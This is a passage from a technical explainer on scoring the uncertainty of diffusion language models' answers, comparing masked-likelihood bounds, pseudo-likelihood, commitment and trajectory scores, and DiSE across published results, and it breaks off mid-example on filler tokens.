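*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured such disagreements on 1,000 web texts by scoring the last 128 tokens of each text in several orders. The mean log-probability per token was −3.00 nats (natural-log units) from left to right and −3.49 in the least favourable order. Over 128 tokens, that difference amounts to a factor of about 10²⁷ in probability. The least favourable order is an extreme case, since finding it requires knowing the text beforehand. Asadov and colleagues found smaller differences on Dream-Coder, where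 the log-probability of a four-token block varied by 0.18 to 0.59 bits with the order.

These measurements are easy to get wrong. Dream-Coder's outputs are shifted by one position, like Dream's, and when Asadov and colleagues deliberately ignored the shift, the variation rose to between 6.9 and 8.3 bits. On the base version, the log-probability of the correct tokens fell from −2.5 to −10.9 bits. Confidence also stopped being informative. With the shift accounted for, tokens that differed between a parallel step and a step-by-step run tended to be in low-confidence blocks. The rank correlations were −0.66 and −0.69 on the two versions, but +0.07 and +0.19 when the shift was ignored. This makes the shift a more plausible cause of the diverging estimates that Chang and colleagues reported for Dream, although here the log-probability stayed finite.

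*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) also points out that one trained network defines a different distribution over texts for each rule the sampler can use to decide which positions to fill next. An answer therefore has no definite probability until someone specifies the rule, including how many tokens it accepts per step.

### Pseudo-likelihood, an older workaround

Researchers met the same difficulty with BERT and its relatives. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, describe the usual workaround and credit it to Salazar and colleagues (2020). A program masks one token at a time, leaves all the others visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens:

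$$\mathrm{PLL}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, y_{i+1}, \dots, y_L)$$

The result is a pseudo-log-likelihood, which overestimates the answer's probability where the parallel product underestimates it. "New" has a probability of 1 when "York" is visible, and so does "York" when "New" is visible. Their product is 1, twice the correct value.

The error is largest for words that consist of several tokens. A rare surname may be split into four fragments, and once three are visible the fourth is almost certain, so the name gets a high score however surprising it is in the sentence. Kauf and Ivanova proposed a correction in 2023, which Kissling and colleagues adopt. When the program masks one fragment, it also masks the later fragments of the same word. If "New York" counted as one word, "New" would have a probability of 0.5 and "York" would have 1, so their product would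 be correct.

The correction does not account for dependencies between different words. Kissling and colleagues tested how well such scores work as confidences on 7,731 facts. For each fact, they wrote competing statements, such as that a person died in Afghanistan or in Iran, and converted the statements' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with a variant of the expected calibration error that puts the same number of answers in each group. The gap was 0.40 to 0.59 for the eight masked models and 0.08 to 0.40 for the left-to-right models. Most of the models were overconfident.

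Size explains part of the difference, because the largest masked model had 561 million parameters and the largest left-to-right model had 12 billion. But the error was still higher for the small BERT model (0.45) than for OPT-125M (0.30), a left-to-right model of about the same size.

Double counting may explain some of the rest. The pseudo-likelihood of a statement includes both the probability of the country given the person and the probability of the person given the country, so the link between them counts twice. If the correct confidence is 0.8 for one country and 0.2 for the other, and both are equally common in general, counting the link twice gives 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. The right country still ranks first, but the confidence is too high.

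### Deriving the masked-likelihood estimate

The parallel product uses predictions made with every token masked, and the pseudo-likelihood uses predictions made with only one token masked. The masked-likelihood estimate uses predictions made with every number of tokens masked, from one to all. Nie and colleagues proposed it for LLaDA, and Vazhentsev and colleagues use it as an uncertainty score. The estimate follows from the chain rule in four steps.

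1. Choose an order σ in which to reveal the L tokens of the answer. The chain rule gives a log-probability for the answer in that order:

$$\log p_\sigma(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p\big(y_{\sigma(k)} \mid y_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, y_{\sigma(k-1)}, x\big)$$

2. Average this over all possible orders. The negative of this average is the masked diffusion loss, as *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows.

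3. Look at the moment when l tokens are still masked. In a random order, every set of l masked tokens is equally likely, and each of the l tokens is equally likely to come next. The expected term at that moment is therefore the mean log-probability of the masked tokens. One pass of the network supplies it.

4. Add up the terms for l = 1 to L. This is the same as drawing l at random, with every value equally likely, and multiplying the expected term by L.

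There are far too many orders and masks to try them all, so a program draws N random maskings and averages:

$$u(x, y) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{L}{l_m} \sum_{i\ \text{masked in}\ z_m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid z_m, x)$$

In this formula, z_m is the finished answer with l_m of its tokens masked, and θ is the network's weights. The factor L / l_m plays the same role as 1/t in the training loss.

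The estimate gives the right result for "New York". With both tokens masked, the inner sum is ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 and L / l is 1, so this case contributes 1.39. With one token masked, the remaining token has probability 1, so this case contributes 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate is their mean, 0.69, which is −ln 0.5.

### Why it is only a bound

The estimate is exact in the city example because both orders give the same probability. When the orders give different probabilities, the estimate of the negative log-probability is too high. If a sampler reveals tokens in random order, its probability of producing a text is the average of the text's probabilities under the different orders, but the estimate averages their negative logarithms. For example, if one order gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.1, the average probability is 0.3, and its negative logarithm is 1.20. The estimate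 is 1.50, the average of the two negative logarithms.

By Jensen's inequality, the second figure is never lower than the first, so the estimate approaches an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood as the number of maskings grows. The size of the gap depends on how much the orders disagree, which varies between answers. A program that ranks answers by the bound may therefore misrank two of them, even with unlimited computation.

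Turok and colleagues also object that the bound applies to a sampler that picks positions at random. LLaDA, Dream and most other large masked models first fill the positions with the most confident predictions, so the estimate describes a way of generating text that hardly anyone uses.

When a fixed rule chooses the positions, a program can instead compute the answer's probability exactly. It starts with the answer fully masked and lets the rule choose positions as it would during generation. It records the probabilities of the answer's tokens at those positions, reveals those tokens and continues. The rule allows only one order for a given text, so the program doesn't need to average over orders and there is no gap. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) had already noted that deterministic orders close the gap in an earlier family of models.

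Turok and colleagues compared the two calculations on six multiple-choice tasks, in which LLaDA did not write an answer but scored the ones on offer:

| Calculation | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, 128 maskings | 54.3% | 0.597 |
| Exact, most confident position first | 56.8% | 0.630 |
| Exact, left to right | 58.5% | 0.644 |

The bound loses some information, but replacing it with an exact calculation does not produce a strong score. The best exact calculation has an AUROC of only 0.644, so most of the weakness on these tasks must have other causes.

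If the model generated the answer itself, the exact calculation repeats the steps of the original run, so the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the commitment probabilities the sampler has already computed. This does not hold for samplers that remask committed tokens or choose positions at random. The exact calculation also does not solve the dependency problem, because the exact probability of "New York" under a sampler that fills both positions at once is 0.25.

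### Sampling noise and models without a mask

The value depends on the masking. In the city example, a single masking gives either 1.39 or 0, never the correct 0.69. With 16 random maskings the standard error is 0.17, and with 128 it is 0.06. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of maskings, so eight times the computation reduces it by less than a factor of three.

Nie and colleagues suggest 128 maskings, and Chang and colleagues say that stable results typically need at least that many. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 16 and found that 128 usually brought no further improvement. These positions are compatible because ranking answers only requires the noise to be small compared with the differences between them, whereas estimating the likelihood of a single answer takes more precision.

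Even 16 maskings take a lot of computation compared with a score that needs no network passes beyond the generation itself. A five-token answer takes at most five denoising steps, so scoring it with 16 maskings needs more than three times as many network passes as generating it. On LLaDA, Chang and colleagues measured 468 seconds per 100 answers for their perplexity baseline, which relies on random masking, and 148 seconds for their own detector, which uses only the original run.

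DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, so it cannot use the estimate. Replacing some tokens with random ones would not give the same quantity, because the derivation needs the probability of hidden tokens given visible ones that are known to be correct, and nothing would mark the random tokens as noise. For DiffusionGemma, Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore use the commitment probabilities in place of the estimate in their combined score.

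### How well the repair works

On the three masked models, the estimate ranks answers better than the sequence probability from the final step. The table gives mean PRRs from Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments. It also shows the means without MMLU, whose one-token answers the researchers did not mask:

| Model | Estimate | Estimate divided by length | Estimate, without MMLU | Sequence probability, without MMLU |
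|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Dream | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| ReFusion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

For answers of several tokens, the estimate roughly triples the PRR, which is good evidence that the wrong factorization makes the score substantially worse. Still, there are better remedies. The mean token entropy at the final step needs no extra computation and has a higher overall mean PRR on Dream and ReFusion, and the average log-probability at commitment does better than the undivided estimate on all three models.

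Some of the estimate's success also comes from answer length. Like sequence probability, it gives longer answers higher uncertainty, so it will do well wherever longer answers are more often wrong. On LLaDA-1.5, dividing the estimate by length lowers the PRR from 0.31 to 0.09 on TriviaQA and from 0.23 to −0.02 on GSM8k. Ranking the answers by length alone would show how much of the 0.31 on TriviaQA came from probability rather than length.

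The per-token figures help reconcile two studies that seem to disagree. Chang and colleagues' perplexity, which was at chance on TriviaQA, also came from random masking. Perplexity is a per-token measure, so it should be compared with the PRR of 0.09, which is also weak. The estimate looks much better in the larger study mainly when the effect of length is not removed.

Dividing the estimate by length helps overall on Dream, raising the PRR from 0.00 to 0.45 on translation from French and from 0.06 to 0.46 on translation from German. The length of a translation depends mostly on the length of the original sentence, so the undivided estimate largely sorts translations by length. But on Dream's TriviaQA answers, division lowers the PRR from 0.48 to 0.37. No version of the estimate is best for every model and task.

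Vazhentsev and colleagues also put the estimate into four methods that sample several answers and use their probabilities. Of the twelve means for three models and four methods, nine rise, one stays the same and two fall, which does not support their claim that the estimate "consistently and substantially improves performance across all methods and datasets". Both falls are on Dream. The mean for semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over answers with different meanings, drops from 0.26 to 0.15. The mean for a length-normalized entropy over the sampled answers drops from 0.29 to 0.08.

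Length is a likelier cause than sampling noise. On Dream's translations, where the undivided estimate is close to useless, semantic entropy's score falls below zero. CoCoA, which multiplies a probability score by the disagreement among sampled answers, scores 0.43 on Dream with the undivided estimate and 0.53 with the divided one, which is the highest mean of any method in the study on that model. Sampling noise is another possible cause, because semantic entropy turns the estimates back into probabilities, and an error of one nat then changes an answer's weight by a factor of 2.7. But the same noise should also harm semantic entropy on LLaDA-1.5, where its score rises from 0.19 to 0.27.

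### Borrowing probabilities from GPT-2

A left-to-right model can score any finished text with a proper chain-rule product, including text from a diffusion model. But GPT-2's perplexity had a mean PRR of 0.05 on LLaDA-1.5's answers and ranked errors in the wrong direction on three of Vazhentsev and colleagues' eight datasets. A correct factorization is not enough for a reliable uncertainty score, because GPT-2's product is the probability of the text under GPT-2 and contains no information about the probabilities LLaDA-1.5 assigned to alternatives during generation.

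GPT-2 also tends to give repetitive text a high probability, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Turok and colleagues saw this when they compared ways of sampling from a 110-million-parameter diffusion model. Filling several tokens per step from left to right produced the most repetitive output. That output had the best perplexity under GPT-2 Large, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated it worst. GPT-2's perplexity matched the judge's preference in only one of seven clear comparisons, while the exact likelihood matched it in all seven. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, both measures matched the judge every time, so the problem is greatest with models that are prone to repetition.

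## Why it matters at which step a probability is read

An uncertainty score has to use the diffusion model's own probabilities, because GPT-2's are no substitute. The diffusion model recomputes each token's probability at every denoising step, so the same formula can give a poor or useful score depending on which step's probabilities it uses.

### One token over four steps

Suppose someone asks a masked diffusion model to name a famous building in Australia's capital. It answers "The Sydney Opera House", committing one token per step. This is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. "The Australian War Memorial" would have been right. With invented numbers, the probability of "Sydney" in second position might develop like this:

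| Step | Visible before the step | Probability of "Sydney" | Token committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.35 | The |
| 2 | The | 0.45 | Sydney |
| 3 | The Sydney | 0.90 | Opera |
| 4 | The Sydney Opera | 0.98 | House |

If "Australian" has a probability of 0.40 at step 2, the model is split almost evenly between a wrong answer and a right one. The commitment probability of 0.45 reflects this near-tie, but the final-step probability of 0.98 does not. Measured as negative log probability, the uncertainty falls from 0.80 to 0.02, even though the network's only new input is the tokens it generated itself, which add no new information about Australia's capital.

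### What is wrong with the final step

By the final step, most positions are visible, but the loss Nie and colleagues use for LLaDA covers only masked positions. Training therefore does not determine whether the network should output 0.98 or 0.5 for a "Sydney" that is already there. The same should hold for Dream, whose developers also used masked diffusion. Dream's outputs are shifted, so the prediction for "Sydney" comes from the position of "The", but attention runs in both directions, so that position can still draw on the visible "Sydney".

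Other designs fix the output at visible positions by rule. MDLM, presented in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), replaces the network's output at every visible position with a copy of the token, a rule called carry-over unmasking. A visible token then has a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0, and it adds nothing to the loss. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) uses the same rule. The final-step sequence probability of "The Sydney Opera House" is then 1 × 1 × 1 times the probability of "House", so the score depends only on the easiest token in the answer.

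LLaDA's network computes probabilities at visible positions, but its sampler assigns these positions a confidence of 1. The "final-step probability" of the same "Sydney" could therefore be 0.98 in the network's raw output and 1 in the sampler's records.

The context at the final step can also inflate a token's probability. "Sydney" makes "Opera House" likely, and "Opera House" then makes "Sydney" look certain, even if it is wrong. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for finding and correcting such errors, calls them premature commitment hallucinations and points out that one early mistake affects all the remaining denoising steps. A probability read at the final step resembles the pseudo-likelihood used with BERT, which scores each token given all the others, except that here the model may also see the token itself. It measures how well the parts of an answer fit together, so a false but coherent answer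 can score well.

### Scores that use earlier steps

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose three scores that use the probabilities from earlier steps. Write z_t for the partly masked sequence that the network receives at step t, and t_i for the step at which the sampler commits position i. The mean negative log commitment probability is

$$u_{\text{commit}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p_i(y_i \mid z_{t_i}, x)$$

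where p_i is the network's distribution for position i. The other two scores average over all T steps. For an answer that fits in one block, they are

$$u_{\text{traj}} = -\frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln \max_{v}\, p_i(v \mid z_t, x), \qquad u_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H\big(p_i(\cdot \mid z_t, x)\big)$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary and H is the entropy. When an answer has several blocks, the program averages within each block and then over the blocks that contain text.

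The paper's formula for trajectory log-probability is missing a minus sign. As written, it would assign higher uncertainty to more confident answers. The published mean PRRs are positive, so the missing sign is probably just a typo.

For "Sydney", the commitment score is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. If "Sydney" is the most probable token at every step, the trajectory score is the mean of 1.05, 0.80, 0.11 and 0.02, which is 0.49. If another token is more probable at some step, the score uses that token's probability instead, so it can fail to reflect a change of answer.

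The trajectory scores also include outputs at visible positions. When the sampler commits one token per step, these make up 6 of the 16 readings for a four-token answer, and their share approaches half as answers get longer. The commitment score uses only outputs that the loss trains. If a fixed rule chooses the positions, this score is the exact negative log-likelihood under that sampler, divided by the answer's length. It is still biased, because the sampler tends to commit a token when its confidence is high.

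None of the three scores needs an extra network pass, but a program has to save the probabilities while the sampler runs. The commitment score also assumes that each position has only one commitment. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, makes this assumption for LLaDA and Dream because their samplers do not change a token once it is committed. If a sampler remasks committed tokens, a position can have several commitments. Vazhentsev and colleagues use the last one, whereas *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) averages over all of them.

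### How much the earlier steps help

The table gives mean PRRs over the eight datasets of Vazhentsev and colleagues:

| Model | Final-step sequence probability | Final-step entropy | Commitment probability | Trajectory log-probability | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Dream | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ReFusion | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
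| DiffusionGemma | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Commitment probability ranks answers better than final-step sequence probability in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the four models, the gain is largest on the two translation sets and TriviaQA, about 0.3 on each. On TriviaQA, PRR rises from 0.05 to 0.43 on LLaDA-1.5 and from 0.15 to 0.68 on Dream.

That comparison changes both the steps used and how values are combined across tokens, because the commitment score is an average per token and sequence probability is a product. Entropy gives a cleaner test because both entropy columns average the same quantity over positions and differ only in the steps they include. Including the earlier steps raises the mean on all four models, by 0.07 to 0.20.

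Final-step entropy still comes closer to matching commitment probability than sequence probability does. It beats commitment probability in 8 of the 32 combinations, including Dream's dialogue summaries (0.25 against 0.03) and ReFusion's mathematics answers (0.32 against 0.25). Most of commitment probability's lead on ReFusion comes from MMLU. Without that dataset, its mean is 0.27, against 0.26 for final-step entropy.

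Choosing between commitment and trajectory scores is harder. Commitment probability has the best mean in the table on LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, while trajectory entropy has the best mean on ReFusion and DiffusionGemma. Trajectory log-probability varies widely between models on mathematics, with a PRR of 0.55 on DiffusionGemma and −0.01 on ReFusion.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured calibration only on LLaDA-1.5, after rescaling each score. Commitment probability had the lowest mean ECE of the methods they compared, at 0.14, against 0.19 for final-step sequence probability. But its ECE was 0.02 on GSM8k and 0.37 on TriviaQA, so the rescaled score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Its ranking is also far from perfect, with a mean PRR of 0.30 and a mean AUROC of 0.635 on DiffusionGemma.

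### The exception on multiple-choice questions

Dream's MMLU answers are the clearest case in which the final step does better. Sequence probability there reaches 0.71, against 0.52 for commitment probability. The results for the other models make this more puzzling:

| Model | Final-step sequence probability, MMLU | Masked-likelihood estimate, MMLU | Commitment probability, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
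| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Dream | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ReFusion | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.55 | not applicable | 0.60 |

The researchers say each answer is a single token generated in a single step. If so, the final step would also be the commitment step, and the two scores would be the same. They differ on all four models, so the scoring program must have computed them from different network passes or different tokens.

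Vazhentsev and colleagues masked nothing when they computed the middle column's estimate on MMLU, so the answer letter was presumably in the network's input when it was scored. The results are close to those of the final-step score and, on all three masked models, much further from those of commitment probability. The final-step score was therefore probably also read with the letter in the input, although filler tokens could explain part of the difference.

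If that is correct, the table compares trained and untrained outputs of the same three masked models. The trained output gives a PRR of about 0.5 on each model. The untrained output's PRR ranges from −0.09 to 0.71, as one might expect since the loss does not constrain that output. Dream's good result may come from its origin in Qwen2.5, though this is only a guess. Dream kept that model's shifted outputs, so the output for the letter may still work much as it did in Qwen2.5.

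### DiSE, a score that uses the finished answer

One method uses the outputs at visible positions on purpose and reports good results. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, call it DiSE. A program gives the network the prompt and the finished answer with nothing masked, runs one pass, and averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that are already there:

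$$\mathrm{DiSE}(X) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid X)$$

X is the prompt followed by the answer, and U is the set of positions included, such as all of them or only the last ten tokens of text. A low value means high uncertainty.

Zhong and colleagues tested DiSE on two versions of LLaDA with four sets of mathematics problems and three output lengths. They sampled five answers per question and compared DiSE with the masked-likelihood estimate and with the perplexity of the answers under LLaMA-3 8B. The mean AUROCs over the twelve settings were:

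| Score | Network passes | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-likelihood estimate | 1 | 0.532 | 0.535 |
| Masked-likelihood estimate | 32 | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| Perplexity under LLaMA-3 8B | 1 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| DiSE | 1 | 0.637 | 0.592 |

DiSE beats the 32-pass estimate in 20 of the 24 settings with a fraction of the computation. Its lead over LLaMA's perplexity on LLaDA-1.5 is less consistent, with each method winning six of the twelve settings. DiSE's higher mean there comes largely from one setting, long answers to an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, where LLaMA's perplexity scores only 0.362.

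DiSE also did well at choosing answers to multiple-choice science questions. On LLaDA, the option with the highest DiSE score was correct 54.2 per cent of the time on ARC-Challenge, compared with 47.8 per cent for the 32-pass estimate. On the harder GPQA, the figures were only 30.1 and 28.6 per cent.

These results are compatible with the objection that training does not constrain the outputs at visible positions. Zhong and colleagues make the same point but argue that the network generalizes to those positions anyway. To test this, they replaced one token of a text with a random one and looked at the network's prediction for that position. The original token was among the five most probable in 88.85 per cent of 20,000 trials. So LLaDA does not simply copy its input, and its outputs at visible positions contain information even though they were not trained. In MDLM these outputs would contain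 no information, because carry-over unmasking gives every visible token a probability of 1 and therefore every answer a DiSE score of 0.

However, a random token is much easier to recognize as wrong than "Sydney" before "Opera House". DiSE should work best when errors make an answer inconsistent. If the working in a mathematics problem leads to 42 but the last line gives 24, the network can assign "24" a low probability. If the working is wrong from the start and the last line agrees with it, the network has less evidence of the error. The AUROC tests used only mathematics problems, and restricting the score to the last ten tokens of text, which usually contain the result, tended to improve it. Short factual answers have no working to check. On LLaDA-1.5's TriviaQA answers, final-step perplexity, which is closely related to DiSE, had a PRR of only 0.04 in the study by Vazhentsev and colleagues.

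The baselines used for comparison also make DiSE look better. In the study that tested commitment probability, the masked-likelihood estimate divided by length had a PRR of −0.02 on LLaDA-1.5's GSM8k answers, while commitment probability reached 0.30. Neither study compared DiSE with commitment probability, so DiSE's results show that regeneration can beat a weak estimate, but not that the end of the run is the best place to read a probability. The comparison would take little compute, since it needs only saved commitment probabilities and one extra pass per answer.

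### Commitment when tokens can keep changing

Vazhentsev and colleagues define commitment as a token's change from masked to unmasked, which never happens in uniform diffusion. They still report a commitment score for DiffusionGemma without giving a separate definition, so the 0.30 in the table depends on a choice that the paper does not explain.

The nearest equivalent to commitment is acceptance by the sampler, but the sampler can accept a token at the same position several times or never. Suppose it accepts "Sydney" at step 3, replaces it with a random token at step 4, and accepts "Canberra" at step 6. The probability at the first acceptance is then for "Sydney", which is not in the answer. A sensible rule would use the probability from the last time the sampler accepted the token that the model finally returns.

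Even that rule can fail, because the sampler may never have accepted some of the returned tokens. In the sampling algorithm in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model returns the most probable token at every position of the last step, whether or not the sampler ever accepted it. The sampler's limit of 0.1 for accepted positions is a total, but its stopping threshold of 0.005 is a mean over 256 positions, which allows a total of 1.28, so sampling may stop before every position has been accepted.

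Acceptance also narrows the range of the probabilities. Except for the last position accepted in a step, an accepted position can have an entropy of at most 0.1, which means that its top token has a probability of about 0.98 or more. These are the probabilities after the sampler has sharpened them with a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over 48 steps. If two options have raw probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, sharpening raises the 0.6 to 0.62 at the first step and to 0.73 at the last, though the network's prediction is the same. Comparing steps fairly therefore requires the network's raw outputs.

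DiffusionGemma avoids the problem of untrained outputs because its loss covers every position. Its final-step scores are still weaker than its trajectory scores, so missing training cannot fully explain the weak final step. The finished context remains a problem, and the stopping rule adds another. Unless a run uses all 48 steps, it ends only once the mean entropy is almost zero, so final-step entropy can differ little between right and wrong answers. The trajectory averages need no definition of commitment and include the steps before the entropy collapsed. They have the two highest means on DiffusionGemma in the table, 0.34 and 0.35.

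## How decoding order and filler tokens distort the average

Commitment and trajectory scores usually rank answers better than final-step scores, but they are still averages over positions, and generation distorts them in two ways. The sampler uses the network's confidences to choose what to commit next, so the values in a commitment score are a biased sample. The output also has a fixed length, so many of its positions may hold filler tokens that are not part of the answer.

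### Why recorded confidences run high

A commitment score uses each position's probability from the step at which it was the highest available, or among the highest. If these probabilities contain random errors, selecting them this way favours overestimates.

Suppose ten positions are open, and at each one the network's top token is right 70 per cent of the time. The confidence at each position is 0.7 plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so average confidence across the ten positions matches accuracy. But the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest confidence averages about 0.85. The sampler fills the position with the highest confidence, which adds a value of about 0.85 to the score for a token that is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

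The excess over 0.70 shrinks as fewer positions remain. The highest of five confidences averages 0.82 and the highest of two averages 0.76, while the last position is the only one left and averages 0.70. If the network makes new errors at every step, the ten recorded values average 0.81. If each position keeps the same error, they average exactly 0.70, because the sampler eventually commits every position and the order does not change the mean. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) makes a similar point, that the sampler determines when each position is measured but not which measurements are kept. Real networks probably fall between the two cases, since each committed token changes the context while the prompt and the weights stay the same.

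The excess can change how answers rank because it depends on how many positions the sampler can choose from. With fresh errors, the recorded values average 0.77 in a block of 5 tokens and 0.86 in a block of 32, the two block sizes Vazhentsev and colleagues used. A system with one cut-off for both short factual answers and worked solutions would therefore be too lenient with the solutions.

### What a confidence threshold adds

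Many samplers commit every position whose confidence reaches a fixed threshold, or only the most confident position if none does. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) uses this rule as its baseline. With a threshold of 0.9, most recorded confidence values lie between 0.9 and 1. Lower values appear only when no position reaches the threshold.

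The network's uncertainty shows up in these forced commitments, and an average can hide it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, 19 committed at a probability of 0.97 and one forced at 0.45. The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, is 0.933. A second answer with all 20 tokens at 0.93 has a geometric mean of 0.930, so it scores as slightly less certain than the first, even though the first depends on a token with a probability of only 0.45.

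Jiang and Park's results for Dream show how little the average can vary. They report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the geometric mean of the commitment probabilities. If the model is overconfident in every confidence group, its mean confidence is the sum of the two figures:

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 0.189 | 0.665 | 0.85 |
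| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 0.424 | 0.455 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.549 | 0.309 | 0.86 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.576 | 0.292 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.762 | 0.100 | 0.86 |

Accuracy varies by a factor of four, while the implied confidence stays between 0.85 and 0.88. The threshold is a likely cause, though averaging over many tokens would also even out the values. The sums are upper limits if some groups are underconfident. They also compare tasks rather than answers to the same task, so the score may still rank answers within a task.

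Vazhentsev and colleagues used a rule other than a fixed threshold for parallel decoding on their masked models, so their results do not show how much a fixed threshold would reduce the ranking ability of commitment probability.

### Easy tokens come first

A sampler that starts with the most confident predictions tends to fill in punctuation and end-of-text tokens first, because the format of an answer is easier to predict than its content. In an output of 64 positions, the network may give end-of-text a probability close to 1 at position 60 before any one answer becomes more likely than the rest. Such tokens raise the average confidence without indicating whether the answer is true.

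End-of-text tokens committed early also restrict the rest of the answer. Suppose a mathematics problem needs 40 tokens of working, but most answers to similar problems in the training data had fewer than 30. The network may confidently predict end-of-text at position 31. Once the sampler commits that token, the whole solution has to fit into 30 positions. The network may then leave out a step and still give the remaining tokens high probabilities, because they suit an answer of that length. Generating in blocks limits this problem, since the sampler can't commit an end-of-text token in a later block until it has finished the earlier ones.

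### Confident mistakes in long additions

Some hard content tokens also look easy because a rule of thumb usually predicts them correctly. Kim and No (2026) studied this in *The Confidence Shortcut* using addition, where it is clear which digits depend on which.

In 2,463 + 3,538 = 6,001, the thousands digits add up to 5, but the first digit of the answer is 6 because the units produce a carry, which passes through two columns that each add up to 9. With random digits, one column in ten adds up to 9, so a rule that uses only the next three columns to the right fails to determine the carry once in a thousand cases. High confidence in that rule is justified on ordinary sums, but not when all three columns add up to 9.

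Kim and No trained a 350,000-parameter network on 20,000 sums of two 32-digit numbers. They then compared two orders of generation, committing one digit per step in both. In one, the sampler committed the highest-confidence digit first. In the other, it went from right to left, which settles each carry before the digit that depends on it. The network received no correct digits in either case.

They also tested two training methods meant to bring training closer to confidence-first sampling. PUMA trains on partly masked answers in which the most confident positions are already filled in, and PAPL gives more weight to tokens that the network already finds easy. The table shows the share of completely correct sums. The long chains contain at least 28 consecutive columns that add up to 9:

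| Training | Ordinary sums, most confident first | Long chains, most confident first | Long chains, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL, weaker setting | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The effect is small with random masking, which is how LLaDA was trained. Across the five test sets with chains, the confidence-first order gave 18 wrong sums out of 2,500, while the right-to-left order gave none. The network could therefore do the calculation, and the order caused the errors. PAPL damaged the predictions themselves, so changing the order barely helped.

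The errors that Kim and No examined were all in the digit just left of a chain. With random masking, the sampler typically committed the wrong digit while 82 per cent of the chain was still masked. With PUMA, it committed the digit left of the chain before any digit in the chain in about a third of cases (751). All 751 predictions followed the rule of thumb, which was right 441 times and wrong 310 times.

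The same thing happened in the base version of LLaDA. On 200 sums with chains of 28 columns, it got 8.5 per cent wrong when it filled in the most confident digit first and none wrong when it worked from right to left. Some of the wrong digits were off by one but had very high confidence. A commitment score would record these high values and average each with the values of 32 other digits, most of them right. Kim and No measured accuracy and did not test uncertainty scores, so it is unclear how many wrong sums such a score would miss.

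Committing the most confident token first sometimes works better than other orders. With random masking, it filled 62.9 per cent of blank Sudoku cells correctly, against 56.5 per cent for a random order. In mazes where the correct path had a corridor of at least 50 cells, it did worse than an order that eliminates dead ends (93 against 100 per cent), but it did better on several sets with shorter corridors. The strategy is riskiest when a token depends on something far away that is still masked.

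### Whether confidence locates the wrong token

A sampler could find wrong tokens and mask them again if they had low confidence. Kim and No tried several remasking methods on the longest carry chains, including one that remasks tokens committed with low confidence. Errors persisted with the PUMA model, and the PAPL model hardly improved. Kim and No also cite *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the confidence of ordinary masked models is unreliable for locating errors when revising code. In that study, training on visibly corrupted text improved correction.

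Masking one digit of the finished sum at a time, as the pseudo-likelihood does, worked better for addition. This check nearly restored the PUMA model's accuracy, but it takes more computation, with 33 predictions for each round of correction. The same check made little difference in mazes with long corridors, where wrong cells tend to be next to one another. When the check masks one wrong cell, its wrong neighbours are still visible and support the same mistake.

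### How filler tokens dilute an answer

Errors are harder still to see when most of the positions in the average are not part of the answer. Suppose an output has 64 positions, and filler tokens have an entropy of 0.02 each. One answer has 5 tokens with an entropy of 1.2, so the network was in real doubt. Another has 30 tokens with an entropy of 0.2. Averaged over all 64 positions, the two look alike:

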